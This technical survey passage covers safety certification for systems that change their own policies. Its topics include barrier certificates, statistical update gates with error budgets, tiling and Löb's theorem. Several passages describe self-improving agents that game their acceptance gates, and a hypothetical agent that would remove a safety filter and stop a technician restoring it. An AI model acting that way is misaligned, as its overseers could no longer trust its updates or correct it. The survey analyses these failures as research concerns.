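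The value can also fall when the policy changes, and the developer may then add the difference to the reserve. In the ideal case, Kleinman's policy iteration for linear systems, each new cost function is no higher than the old one at the current state, so the changes never use any of the reserve.

The developer must fix the total of the e_k in advance but can choose the individual values later. A gate can enforce the limit by refusing any hand-over that would take the reserve below zero. The gate needs an accurate reading of the current state, and every certificate must be correct. If the procedure that accepts certificates sometimes makes mistakes, those mistakes need a separate error budget.

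The rule follows easily from known results. The proof in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) uses the same inequality in discrete time. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) restarts the bound at a later, random time from the state the system has reached by then, as a hand-over requires. The most similar published result is a lemma that Anand, Jagtap and Zamani (2021), in *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, derive from work by Kushner in 1965. It bounds the chance of failure by the certificate's starting value plus all the increases it may accumulate.

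Anand and colleagues work in continuous time over a fixed period. They allow a separate certificate for each mode only if the switches happen at random, at known rates. Unlike the hand-over rule, their theorem therefore does not cover cases where a developer or a learning algorithm decides when to switch.

### Training the next certificate with the next policy

Re-certification is practical only if developers can produce certificates at least as fast as the policy changes. Anand and colleagues took three hours on average to compute each certificate in an example with two state variables, using polynomials with 21 coefficients. At that rate, one computer could certify about eight versions a day, while a learning algorithm may change its policy many times a second. Developers therefore certify occasional versions instead of every training step, or look for faster ways to obtain the next proof.

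Luo and Ma make the certificate part of the training loop. Their barrier function meets two of its three conditions almost by construction. For a single starting state x₀ it has the form

h(x) = 1 − softplus(f(x) − f(x₀)) − u(x).

Here f is a neural network, and softplus is a smooth function that is always positive and equals about 0.69 at zero. The hand-written function u is close to 0 in typical safe states and above 1 in every unsafe state. Whatever f computes, h is about 0.31 at the starting state and negative in every unsafe state.

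Training only has to satisfy the remaining condition, that one step never leads out of the region where h is at least 0. The algorithm searches that region for the states with the worst predicted successors and adjusts f to correct them. Because f changes little from one training step to the next, each search starts from the bad states already found.

When the algorithm collects data, it considers several exploratory actions and takes one whose predicted next states all stay inside the region. If there is none, it uses the certified policy's action, so the old version protects the system while the algorithm gathers data for the next one. The algorithm then improves the policy under the conditions of the current barrier function, so both the old and the new policy are covered until training replaces the function.

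The construction also makes every new barrier function positive at the starting state, so the next run can begin there under the new version. Switching versions in the middle of a run would require a further check that the new barrier function h is at least 0 at the state the system has reached.

This training does not prove that the conditions hold, so a developer who needs a proof still has to run a verifier on the finished certificate.

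### Checking only the parts that changed

A neural network verifier usually divides the state space into many small regions and proves the certificate's condition in each. After a small change to the policy, most of those proofs may still hold. *Incremental verification* keeps the old regions and the margin by which the condition held in each, and repeats the proof only where the change could have eliminated that margin.

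In the one-variable system x' = 1.2x + u, for example, the old policy with k = 0.3 gives a next state of 0.9x. This leaves a slack of 1 − 0.9|x| to the limit of 1, which is smallest at the edge of the safe set, where it is 0.1. If the new policy's action differs from the old one by at most 0.1 in every state, the new policy is safe without any new check. If it differs by up to 0.28, only the states with |x| above 0.8, a fifth of the safe set, need checking.

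The saving depends on how much slack the old proof left. A policy that works close to the safety limit has little slack, and training for performance often pushes policies towards that limit. A small change to the weights can also cause a large change in the actions, so the verifier has to bound the change in the actions, not just the change in the weights.

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, reuse an old certificate after the environment has changed. Their case is a certified controller that meets an obstacle that was not there when its developers proved it safe. The method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old policy and certificate outside it. Inside the box, it looks for a new certificate in three stages:

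1. It keeps the policy and adjusts only the certificate, reusing what the old network had learned. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.
2. If that fails, it adjusts the policy and the certificate together.
3. As a last resort, it retrains both, but only for the states inside the box.

Two certificates that are valid in their own regions do not make the whole system safe, for the same reason as in the two-matrix example. The system may cross into the box at a state that the new certificate does not cover. The paper therefore adds conditions on the crossings. Its certificates are at most 0 on the safe side, and after one step a certificate's value may be at most a fixed fraction λ of its current value. A step into the box has to satisfy a similar inequality, with the old certificate evaluated before the step and the new one after it. For a step out of the box, the two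 certificates are swapped. For safety alone, it would be enough for the certificate in force after each crossing to be at most 0. The paper's conditions are stricter, and it checks them by computing which states the system can cross from.

In tests on four simulated tasks with five new obstacles, the repair succeeded every time and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases and took 17.3 times as long when it succeeded. The repaired systems earned 16.2% less reward than the original policy. During the repair, the old certificate does not protect against the new obstacle, so the system has to stop or stay away from the obstacle.

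The trigger in these tests was a new obstacle, not a learning policy. But the second and third stages do change the policy, and the proof outside the box remains valid because the policy there stays exactly the same. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, since changing a network's weights can alter its actions in every state. To use this method for a learning system, a developer would have to confine each update to a region, for instance by training a separate network for that region.

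### Checking a certificate while the system runs

Full verification covers states that the system may never visit. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check the certificate only where the system is about to go. If a sufficiently precise check needs 100 grid points along each of six state variables, the full grid has a trillion points, while a grid along a single trajectory needs about 100.

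The future trajectory is unknown, so the monitor computes a region certain to contain it for a short time ahead, and a verifier checks the certificate's conditions throughout that region. If the check fails, the monitor raises a warning and a fail-safe can take over.

The monitor has to look far enough ahead to make up for its delay. If a car needs 2 seconds to stop and the monitor reads the state every 0.1 seconds, each check has to look 2.2 seconds ahead and finish within 0.1 seconds. Each result then still covers at least 2 seconds when the next one replaces it. Henzinger and colleagues prove that under these conditions the warning always comes early enough. They tested the monitor on a simulation of one satellite approaching another, and report that it detected violations with little extra computation.

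The monitor does not need access to the policy. If the region allows for every action the controller could take, the developer can replace the policy without changing the monitor. However, a passed check shows only that the certificate holds for the next 2.2 seconds, and the following check may fail. Indefinite safety still depends on a fail-safe that works from every state where a warning can occur, as the backup does in the Simplex architecture. The region is also larger than the set of states the system will reach, so some warnings will be false.

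### Re-running the checks at every release

Developers of software agents that use tools rarely have equations from which to prove a barrier function. Instead, they can state a few properties that every version must have and test for them before each release. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes this practice in Antahkarana, an open-source platform for running AI agents. The developer writes the tests for each capability before adding it, and each new version must pass those tests and all the earlier ones.

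The central property is that no action takes effect without a single-use permit, which a control component issues only after approving that action. Soni describes this mechanism as a small finite model and checks all 291 reachable states. The developer also builds deliberately broken versions of the model to confirm that the checker can detect violations. In the version where an action can bypass the control component, the checker finds a violation in four steps. To keep the model consistent with the program, the release process replays recorded runs through the model and stops if the model does not allow one of them.

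Soni then followed the platform through six more releases, which added features such as long-term memory, groups of cooperating agents, and a loop in which the system improves its own models. The original properties held at every release without rewording, and the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. In one experiment, the improvement loop raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a candidate that had only become more confident.

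All these results come from the platform's developer, and no one else has reported checking them. The exhaustive check covers a 291-state model, not the program itself. Replaying runs can reveal mismatches between the two but cannot prove there are none. The main property requires every action to have a permit, so it does not depend on what the agents have learned, and it still holds if the control component approves an unsafe action by mistake.

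## Accepting a small chance of error per change and limiting the total

Proofs of the kind described so far are hard to obtain for large learned systems. It is easier to run a statistical test that compares the old and new versions on the same sampled tasks, and to accept the change if there is strong enough evidence that the new version is better.

Any such test will sometimes accept a bad change, so the designer also sets an *error budget*, a limit on the total probability of wrong acceptances over all changes, however many there are.

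### Why a fixed error rate fails

The chance of accepting at least one bad policy grows over repeated changes. If bad changes keep coming, the gate in the earlier example, which accepts a bad policy 1% of the time, has a 63% chance of at least one wrong acceptance after 100 changes. A stricter test only delays this. At 0.1% per change, the chance reaches 63% after 1,000 changes.

The total stays bounded if the permitted error shrinks fast enough from one test to the next. One schedule allows the k-th test an error probability of

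α_k = d/[k(k+1)],

where d is the whole budget. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the sum over the first K tests is d(1 − 1/(K+1)), which is always below d.

Stricter tests need more data. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a paper they revised in 2026, give a sample size that is enough for a simple test on paired comparisons, where each comparison yields a difference in score between −1 and 1:

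n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

Here μ is the true average gain, α is the permitted error and β is the chance of missing a real gain. The table uses d = 0.01, a true gain of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Test | Permitted error | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 200 | about 10,200 |
| 10th | 1 in 11,000 | about 14,900 |
| 100th | 1 in 1,010,000 | about 19,900 |
| 10,000th | 1 in 10 billion | about 29,400 |

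The hundredth test allows 1/5,000 of the first test's chance of error but needs only about twice the data, because the sample size depends on the logarithm of the permitted chance of error. The size of the gain matters far more, since detecting a gain of 0.005 instead of 0.05 takes 100 times as many comparisons, or about a million at the first test.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

The paper's name refers to the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a test. They prove that, over an unlimited number of attempts, the probability that the system ever accepts a change that does not improve its score is at most d.

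The theorem has two main conditions. First, whatever happened before attempt k, the test must accept a non-improving candidate with probability at most α_k. Second, the designer must fix α_k before seeing the test data, and the α_k must add up to at most d in every case. The probability of any wrong acceptance is then at most the sum of the probabilities for each attempt, and so at most d. This holds even if the tests are not independent, so the system may use everything it has learned from earlier tests to choose its next proposal.

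The developer has to freeze a candidate before drawing the data used to test it. Every attempt uses up some of the error budget, including failed and interrupted ones, and a restart must not reset the count. A developer who tests twenty variants and keeps the best has made twenty attempts, unless a joint test covers them all.

If the scoring function stays the same throughout, every accepted change raises the score with probability at least 1 − d. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will accept any changes.

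The sample-size formula requires the developer to choose the number of comparisons in advance. For tests that a developer can check at any time, Wu and colleagues use the same argument as for a supermartingale certificate. A gambler starts with one dollar and stakes a fifth of her money on each comparison, betting that the new version does better. Her money is multiplied by 1.2 if the new version wins by a full point and by 0.8 if it loses by a full point. If the new version is no better, the game is fair or unfavourable to her, so by Ville's inequality she has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars. The gate accepts the change once she has 1/α_k dollars. The bound covers all times at once, so the developer can check the results after every comparison and stop early.

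The size of the stake affects how many good changes get through. With a true gain of 0.10 and outcomes of plus or minus one, a gambler who always stakes a fifth of her money slowly loses in the long run, even though each bet favours her. In one experiment, a test using this stake and at most 512 comparisons would detect a gain of 0.10 only 4.6% of the time at the tenth attempt. No test with the same error limit and data could detect it more than 14.6% of the time.

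The guarantee also depends on a *protected verification layer*, which contains the evaluator, the test data, the code for the test and the record of the budget. The system can change its model, training procedure or task code, but not this layer. Changing the layer requires a separate argument that the new rules are valid. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) similarly describes a system that keeps all its safeguards in parts the agent cannot modify.

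### What the experiments show about the budget

In Wu and colleagues' main numerical experiment, a program approximates integrals by dividing the range of integration into between 8 and 64 intervals. Its score is the share of 36 test integrals that it computes within a given tolerance. A change alters the number of intervals. Each run had 40 rounds of proposals, and there were 2,000 runs per tolerance. The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.001.

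| Policy | Runs with at least one non-improving change | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight comparisons only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Confirmation, 5% error per test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Confirmation, 5% error in total | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Rejecting everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Confirmation helped, since every run in which screening alone made a mistake included a change that lowered the score. But in this test the total budget was no better than a fixed error rate, and it used slightly more data. At a tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made no mistakes and reached the same final score as the other two policies that accepted changes.

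A synthetic experiment shows more clearly how the total budget reduces the number of useful changes accepted. When the largest available gain was 0.10, the system with a total budget accepted on average 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with about 1.3 with the fixed 5% rate. The budget reduced the share of runs with a wrong acceptance from about 4% to 0.15%, but almost all the wrongly accepted changes it prevented had no effect, and the fixed rate did little damage over 40 rounds. The argument for the budget is about much longer runs, which the paper does not test.

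Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on two attempts to update an image classifier. In 25,000 comparisons for the first, the new version alone was correct on 3,941 images and the old version alone on 954, so the gate accepted the update. The second candidate had looked 0.43 percentage points better during development, but the fresh comparisons split 401 to 405, so the gate rejected it.

### A higher score is not an invariant set

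The theorem certifies that a declared score improves, not that the system never leaves a safe set. Suppose the score is the share of deliveries a robot completes. A new version might complete 97% instead of 95% but hit a pedestrian once in 10,000 trips, which the old version never did. The gate would correctly accept the new version because the score rose. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses.

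Putting safety into the score helps only partly. If the score is the share of trips without a collision, the gate can certify that a new version collides less often. But a collision rate of 0.1% per trip still gives a 63% chance of at least one collision in 1,000 trips, so the robot can become steadily safer and still be almost certain to collide eventually.

The budget can support an invariance guarantee if the gate tests certificates instead of scores. If every certificate is correct, the hand-over rule for supermartingale certificates bounds the chance of ever failing by the first certificate's starting value V₀ plus the rises e₁, e₂, … at the changes of policy. Suppose the gate accepts incorrect certificates with total probability at most d. Until the first wrong acceptance the old proof applies, and a wrong acceptance ever happens with probability at most d, so the bound becomes

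d + V₀ + e₁ + e₂ + …

If d, V₀ and the sum of all the rises are each 1%, the system has at most a 3% chance of ever failing. The test itself is difficult because a certificate's condition has to hold in every state where the proof uses it. Testing a random sample of states cannot establish this without a limit on how quickly the functions change between states.

### Gradual deterioration in medical software

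The problem of approving an endless series of updates arose earlier in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration had historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting companies agree on a procedure in advance and then deploy updates without further review. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied what such a procedure would have to guarantee. Wu and colleagues cite the version published in 2021 as a primary forerunner of their method.

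A diagnostic algorithm has at least two scores, its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Requiring both to rise at every update would block many useful changes. Feng and colleagues therefore accept an update if neither score falls by more than a set margin and at least one rises.

This rule allows *bio-creep*, a gradual decline through steps that each look acceptable. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and each update lowers one score by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, alternating which score falls. The rule permits each update because the loss is within the margin, but after two updates both scores are 1.25 points lower. This decline doesn't require any statistical error. In a simulation of this pattern, a policy that compared each candidate only with the latest approved version approved almost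 nine updates on average, and both scores fell from about 0.79 to 0.72.

The remedy is to compare each candidate with every version approved so far and keep the errors in those comparisons within a budget. In the same simulation, this method approved about one update, and both scores ended at about 0.78. In a second simulation, where proposals alternately got better and worse, it ended at 0.80, compared with 0.71 for approving everything and 0.70 for never updating.

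Feng and colleagues apply their error budget to a moving window. With the settings they used, the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 consecutive periods is at most 0.2. This allows up to about 1.3 expected bad approvals over 100 periods, and the limit keeps growing with time. An infinitely long window would give an indefinite guarantee, but the policy would then use up its budget without regaining any and gradually lose the ability to approve anything, which statisticians call *alpha-death*. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss of useful updates. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy handling the updates in between.

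The simulations limited how much data each test could gather, which explains the apparent conflict with the slowly growing data requirement in the table above. Each period brought a few hundred new patients, and a candidate expired after three to ten periods. If a test cannot collect more data as its permitted error shrinks, it detects fewer and fewer real improvements.

The guarantee also assumes that the data come from the same distribution over the whole period, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes. In Feng and colleagues' test where the better model changed over time, their policy averaged 0.69 on both scores, slightly worse than the 0.71 from keeping the original model.

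### Agents that change their own test conditions

An agent that rewrites itself can cause such a shift, because it helps produce the situations used to judge its next version. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) addresses this problem. Its design keeps a language model frozen and lets the agent change only a small component that steers the model and the *harness*, which consists of the prompts, tools and code around the model. One part of the design, which builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine, runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks, computes a lower bound on the gain at an error level taken from a fixed error budget, and subtracts a correction for how much the change itself may shift the distribution of results.

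Sengupta does not claim to prove that the total error stays bounded. The correction requires a known limit on how strongly the agent's changes affect its environment, and the check for changing conditions comes from work that assumed conditions change because of outside causes. The rule also accepts a change whose lower bound is below zero, within a set tolerance. Since each change is compared with the current version, small losses could add up, as in bio-creep.

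The gate was too slow for the live tests, so Sengupta left it out. The tests used 52 software-repair tasks, and the rest of the design raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These results don't show whether the gate works.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study a related risk, that an agent improves on tasks it used to fail but gets worse on tasks it used to complete. Their rule accepts a change only if the agent gains at least a minimum amount on the failed tasks and its average score on the others moves by no more than a set limit in either direction. If the agent fails 30% of its tasks and the limit is 0.05, the other 70% can lower the overall score by at most 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. The gain from the failed tasks must exceed this loss plus the measurement error. If the error probabilities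 of the separate steps add up to at most a chosen total, then with probability at least one minus that total, the score rises by at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each accepted step.

A limit on average loss does not protect particular tasks. With a limit of 0.05, an agent could come to always fail on 5% of the tasks it used to always complete. The rule would allow this change even if those were the safety-relevant tasks.

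The rule also puts a ceiling on improvement. With a pass-or-fail score, the most an agent can gain is its failure rate. Once that rate is below about 4.8%, even a perfect fix gains less than the losses the rule assumes under its 0.05 limit, so the rule rejects every change, however precise the measurements. Cai and colleagues get past this ceiling with a second rule that measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest permitted ones. Gains still become harder to verify as the score nears its maximum. When the score is within u of the maximum, the number of runs any valid test needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/u.

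They tested the approach on data-science programming problems, using three methods that each generated 96 candidate changes. On separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of each method's candidates appeared to meet the target for improvement, but the gate accepted two of the 288. For one rejected candidate, extra runs later supported a real improvement of at least 5.5 percentage points on those tasks. The original test had estimated its gain on failed tasks at 14.6 points, but with 48 validation tasks the lower bound was 3.8, below the 5 points the rule required.

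### Scrivens's impossibility claim

Scrivens argues that this loss of useful changes is unavoidable for any gate that classifies proposed changes as safe or unsafe by their features. Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and t_n the probability that it accepts a safe one. Unlimited safe self-improvement would require the sum of the δ_n to be finite while the sum of the t_n is infinite. Scrivens proves that this is impossible if δ_n falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, as the schedule d/[k(k+1)] does.

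The proof relies on safe and unsafe changes overlapping in the features that the classifier sees. If no combination of features is more than C times as common among safe changes as among unsafe ones, a gate that accepts a fraction δ of the unsafe changes accepts at most a fraction Cδ of the safe ones. The t_n then have a finite sum whenever the δ_n do. For bell-shaped distributions no such C exists, because nearly all changes far out in one tail are safe. Scrivens uses a standard inequality to show that t_n is at most a constant times δ_n^β, with β below 1. For example, if δ_n = 1/n² and β = 3/4, t_n is at most a constant times 1/n^1.5, so the t_n still have a finite sum.

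The limit is severe if the overlap is fixed. For two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, and a gate allowed to accept one unsafe change on average over its lifetime, Scrivens reports that the best possible classifier accepts about 9 of 100 safe changes, 33 of 10,000 and 87 of a million.

Scrivens states an exception to the impossibility for schedules that fall more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n). Their sum is also finite, but the t_n can add up to infinity. Sengupta's gate uses a schedule of this kind. The exception matters little in practice, because the figures of 9, 33 and 87 hold for any schedule with the same total risk.

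### The eighteen classifiers

Scrivens tested eighteen classifiers that accepted or rejected changes to the simulated robot controller with 240 weights. Three were built for the task. Over 500 steps, one kept a constant error rate and accumulated an expected 184 false acceptances. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected every change after step 42. The third accumulated an expected 45 false acceptances.

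The other fifteen combined standard methods with different features. Over 200 steps, their false acceptances totalled 49 to 89 and their correct acceptances 64 to 112. A deep network that classified all its training examples correctly still had totals of 52 false and 66 correct acceptances. It had memorised the examples and learned little that carried over to new ones.

These results show that the classifiers were poor, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. None of the fifteen standard classifiers had an error limit that tightened over time, and a constant error rate always adds up to an infinite total. Scrivens gives the same explanation for another experiment on artificial data, in which the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones and still counted as a failure.

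The theorem also does not apply to some of the classifiers. They received all 240 weights as input, and in this experiment the weights determine whether a controller is safe, because the safety test is a fixed simulation. The safe and unsafe groups therefore do not overlap, and a classifier with this input could in principle be perfect. The distance check that Scrivens proposes as the alternative is also a yes-or-no rule on the weights. It can avoid errors only because the safe region around the original controller contains no unsafe weights. Unlike the classifiers, it relies on a proven margin and a limit on sensitivity.

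### More evidence reduces the overlap

The theorem's assumption of a fixed overlap fails when the gate can run more comparisons in later tests. The average of n comparisons varies less as n grows, so the separation between a change with a gain of 0.05 and one with no gain increases with the square root of n. If single comparisons have a standard deviation of 1, the separation is 0.05√n standard deviations of the average, or about 5 with the 10,200 comparisons of the first test and about 7 with the 19,900 of the hundredth. The gate in the table therefore keeps an 80% chance of accepting each such improvement, while its total chance of error never exceeds 1%. Both of Scrivens's conditions hold, and the first hundred tests require about 1.8 million comparisons.

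Scrivens's own data support this. A gate modelled on a standard method for constrained learning accumulated 17 false acceptances when it could simulate only part of each controller's behaviour, and none with full simulations. A gate modelled on a safety shield accumulated 54 with partial simulations and none with full ones. Scrivens objects that such gates effectively run the computationally demanding safety test. That is true, but it shows only that they need a lot of computation, not that they are impossible.

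Wu and colleagues prove a narrower limit that does hold for their kind of gate. It applies when any test result is at most C times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change, where C is the same for every attempt. The expected number of acceptances is then at most C × d, so the system eventually stops changing. With 512 comparisons of plus or minus one, C is 2^512, which is far too large for the bound to show when the system will stop. A gate avoids this limit if its tests can grow.

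Whether growing tests remain practical depends on how small a gain they have to detect. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.05 at most twenty times, so if improvement continues indefinitely, the gains must shrink toward zero. If the hundredth gain were 0.0001, detecting it would take about five billion comparisons.

Checking for safety does not have this problem if the failure rate that counts as unsafe stays fixed. Suppose a safe change never fails and an unsafe one fails in at least 1 run in 1,000. A gate that accepts a change after n runs without a failure accepts every safe change, and it accepts an unsafe one with probability at most 0.999^n. With d = 0.01, the gate needs about 5,300 runs for the first change and 13,800 for the hundredth. If the limit is 1 failure in a million runs, the first change needs about 5.3 million runs.

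## Agents that verify their own successors, and reflective stability

The statistical gate of Wu and colleagues relies on a protected layer that the agent cannot change. An agent that can rewrite all of its own code has no such layer. Its safety constraint survives only if the agent chooses to keep it and can ensure that the next version does the same. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, makes it hard to prove that the next version will keep it.

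### Keeping a constraint by choice

Reflective stability is close to what Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call *tiling* in *Understanding Trust*. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, so they repeat from one version to the next. The paper makes this precise by comparing an agent at two times, where the earlier agent trusts the later one if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the later one.

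Whether an agent is reflectively stable depends on which modifications it can make. It may be stable when it can change only k, but unstable when it can also change its sensors. A property rarely tiles alone, because anything the argument for keeping it depends on must tile too. An agent that stays in the safe set only because crashes raise its repair bill will drop the constraint once it stops caring about the bill.

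An invariance certificate shows that a system's states stay in a set under given dynamics, regardless of what anyone wants. Reflective stability means that an agent would choose to keep a constraint when modifying itself, whether or not the constraint achieves its purpose, so either property can hold without the other.

Suppose an agent controls x' = 1.2x + u through the filter that keeps |x| ≤ 1, and its only goal is to minimize control effort. It always proposes u = 0, so from x = 0.5 the state soon reaches 1, where the filter has to apply u = −0.2 at every step. The safe set is invariant as long as the filter runs, but the agent would use no control effort without the filter, so it would remove it if it could.

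Now suppose another agent's goal is to keep |x| ≤ 1, and it would reject any rewrite that weakened this goal. It uses k = 0.7 because its world model has a growth factor of 1.2, but wear has raised the true factor to 1.8, so the state leaves the safe set, as in the earlier example. The agent preserved its goal but failed to achieve it because its model was wrong.

The two ideas become connected when the agent can modify its own code. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as separate from its environment, whereas a real agent is a physical part of it. In the filter example, the state then has to record whether the filter is on. The designer needs the set "|x| ≤ 1 and filter on" to be invariant, which depends on whether the agent ever removes the filter. The invariance proof therefore needs a premise about the agent's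 choices.

The same definition applies when people want to change the system. Demski and colleagues describe a *corrigible* AI system as one that is content to let humans act, including when they come to modify it or shut it down. The effort-saving agent would fail here too, because it would have a reason to stop a technician from putting the filter back.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a *proof searcher*, which generates candidate rewrites together with proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, the resources computation uses and what the designer knows about the environment. When the searcher proves that making a particular rewrite now gives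 higher utility than leaving the code as it is, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the searcher as well.

A program can extend a proof only through six instructions, none of which can insert an incorrect theorem, so the machine does not need to check separately whether a proof is valid.

Schmidhuber argues that these rewrites are globally optimal, because the option of leaving the code as it is includes everything the searcher might find later. In the example, let utility be the negative of the total future cost, where each step costs x² + u². From x = 1, keeping k = 0.7 costs 1.987 in total. Suppose the searcher considers a rewrite that switches to k = 0.71, which costs 1.979, and deletes the searcher. If the searcher would otherwise find the best value, k ≈ 0.794, one step later, then waiting costs 1.49 for the current step and 0.488 afterwards, or 1.978 in total. The rewrite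 is worse than waiting, so a machine with true axioms can never prove that the rewrite is better.

The optimality is relative to the axioms and the utility function, and neither has to include a safety constraint. A rewrite can raise the expected score and still cause more collisions, like the delivery-robot update that a statistical gate would accept. Schmidhuber notes that a designer could instead use a worst-case utility function. But if the environment axioms are false, the proofs apply to a different environment from the one the machine is in.

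Schmidhuber also accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, either at all or within its limits of time and memory. He thinks this should not worry us, because humans could not do much without a proof either. But developers do accept changes without proofs, by testing them. Wu and colleagues say the practical difficulty is obtaining a model and a proof for changes to complex learning systems. The statistical tests that replace the proof establish much less than Schmidhuber's comparison of entire futures.

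Many AI systems that now take part in their own development also rely on tests. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, describe the usual pattern, in which an agent proposes a change to itself and an automated gate accepts or rejects it. The change may be a code patch, a rewritten prompt, newly trained weights or a different rule for using tools. The gate may be a suite of tests, an automated reviewer, or a reward model, which is a model trained to score results. They report a failure that is now routine in practice, in which a system that can anticipate the gate optimises for passing it instead of for the intended goal. Wu and colleagues mention a related design, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses test results to guide its search through changes to its own code.

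### Approving a successor whose actions the agent cannot predict

If an agent could predict every action of a capable successor, it could take those actions itself and would gain little from the successor. The agent therefore has to approve the successor on more abstract grounds, a problem that a change of k does not raise. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection* (named after the writer Vernor Vinge), ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

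One natural reason for an agent to approve its successor is that the successor acts only on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) models agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, which approve similar agents in turn, but the most direct way of building such agents fails.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show where this kind of verification fails. Their agent makes one observation and chooses one action. It has a *fallback policy*, which gives a default action such as doing nothing, and a *suggester*, a clever but not fully trusted program. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof, in a formal proof system T, that the action's expected utility is at least that of the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the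 proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default.

Anyone who believes that the theorems of T are true can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however unreliable the suggester is. The agent should be able to use the same reasoning to approve a new version of itself, with a new suggester, a new fallback policy and a proof system T'. To do so, it has to prove in T that

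1. the value of the rewrite is the average value of what the new version will do, over the observations it may make;
2. if the new version always took its own default action, it would do at least as well as the old default;
3. the new version does at least as well as its own default action.

Fallenstein and Soares assume points 1 and 2, which concern the environment and the new default. For point 3, the agent reads the new version's code and proves that the new version always takes either the default or an action with a valid proof in T'. To finish the argument, the agent needs the principle "if T' proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it is". It needs this general trust in T' because it doesn't know which proofs the new suggester will find.

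### Löb's theorem

The obvious choice is to let the new version use the same proof system, so that T' = T. Löb's theorem rules this out. For any T strong enough to reason about arithmetic and its own proofs, and any statement φ, it states:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it can already prove φ. The proof of this result uses a self-referential sentence S, of the kind Gödel constructed, that is equivalent in T to "if T proves S, then φ".

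1. Suppose that T proves S. Then T proves "if T proves S, then φ", since that is what S says. T also proves that it proves S, because it can check the proof. Putting these together, T proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
2. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Hence T proves "if T proves S, then φ".
3. That is S, so T proves S.
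4. T can check this proof too, so T proves that it proves S. Together with step 2, this means that T proves φ.

Let φ be the statement "action u keeps the state in the safe set". An agent that trusts T in general accepts, for every u, that u is safe if T proves it safe. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every u is safe. At x = 1 this includes u = 5, which takes the state to 6.2.

Trusting T in general includes accepting that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 ≠ 1, this means that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so its proofs cannot serve as a safety check.

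If the agent instead uses an ordinary system, such as the standard axioms of set theory, its proofs remain trustworthy but it cannot prove point 3. It then cannot approve even an obviously safe rewrite that leaves its design unchanged. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine meets the same obstacle. To approve a rewrite, it must prove that the rewrite is better than continuing as a Gödel machine. But it cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent, so it cannot rule out that continuing would mean using an inconsistent system that accepts any action and happens to accept the best one. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem could still be correct, because it concerns rewrites for which the machine has found a proof, but on this argument there may be no such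 rewrites.

The problem also affects agents that don't work with proofs. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on standard logics of knowledge and belief, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics satisfy the conditions used in steps 1 to 4. Once such a logic can express self-referring sentences, it becomes inconsistent. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief. Whether an agent built on either logic could approve its own successors is a separate question.

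### Trust that runs out, and trust that goes too far

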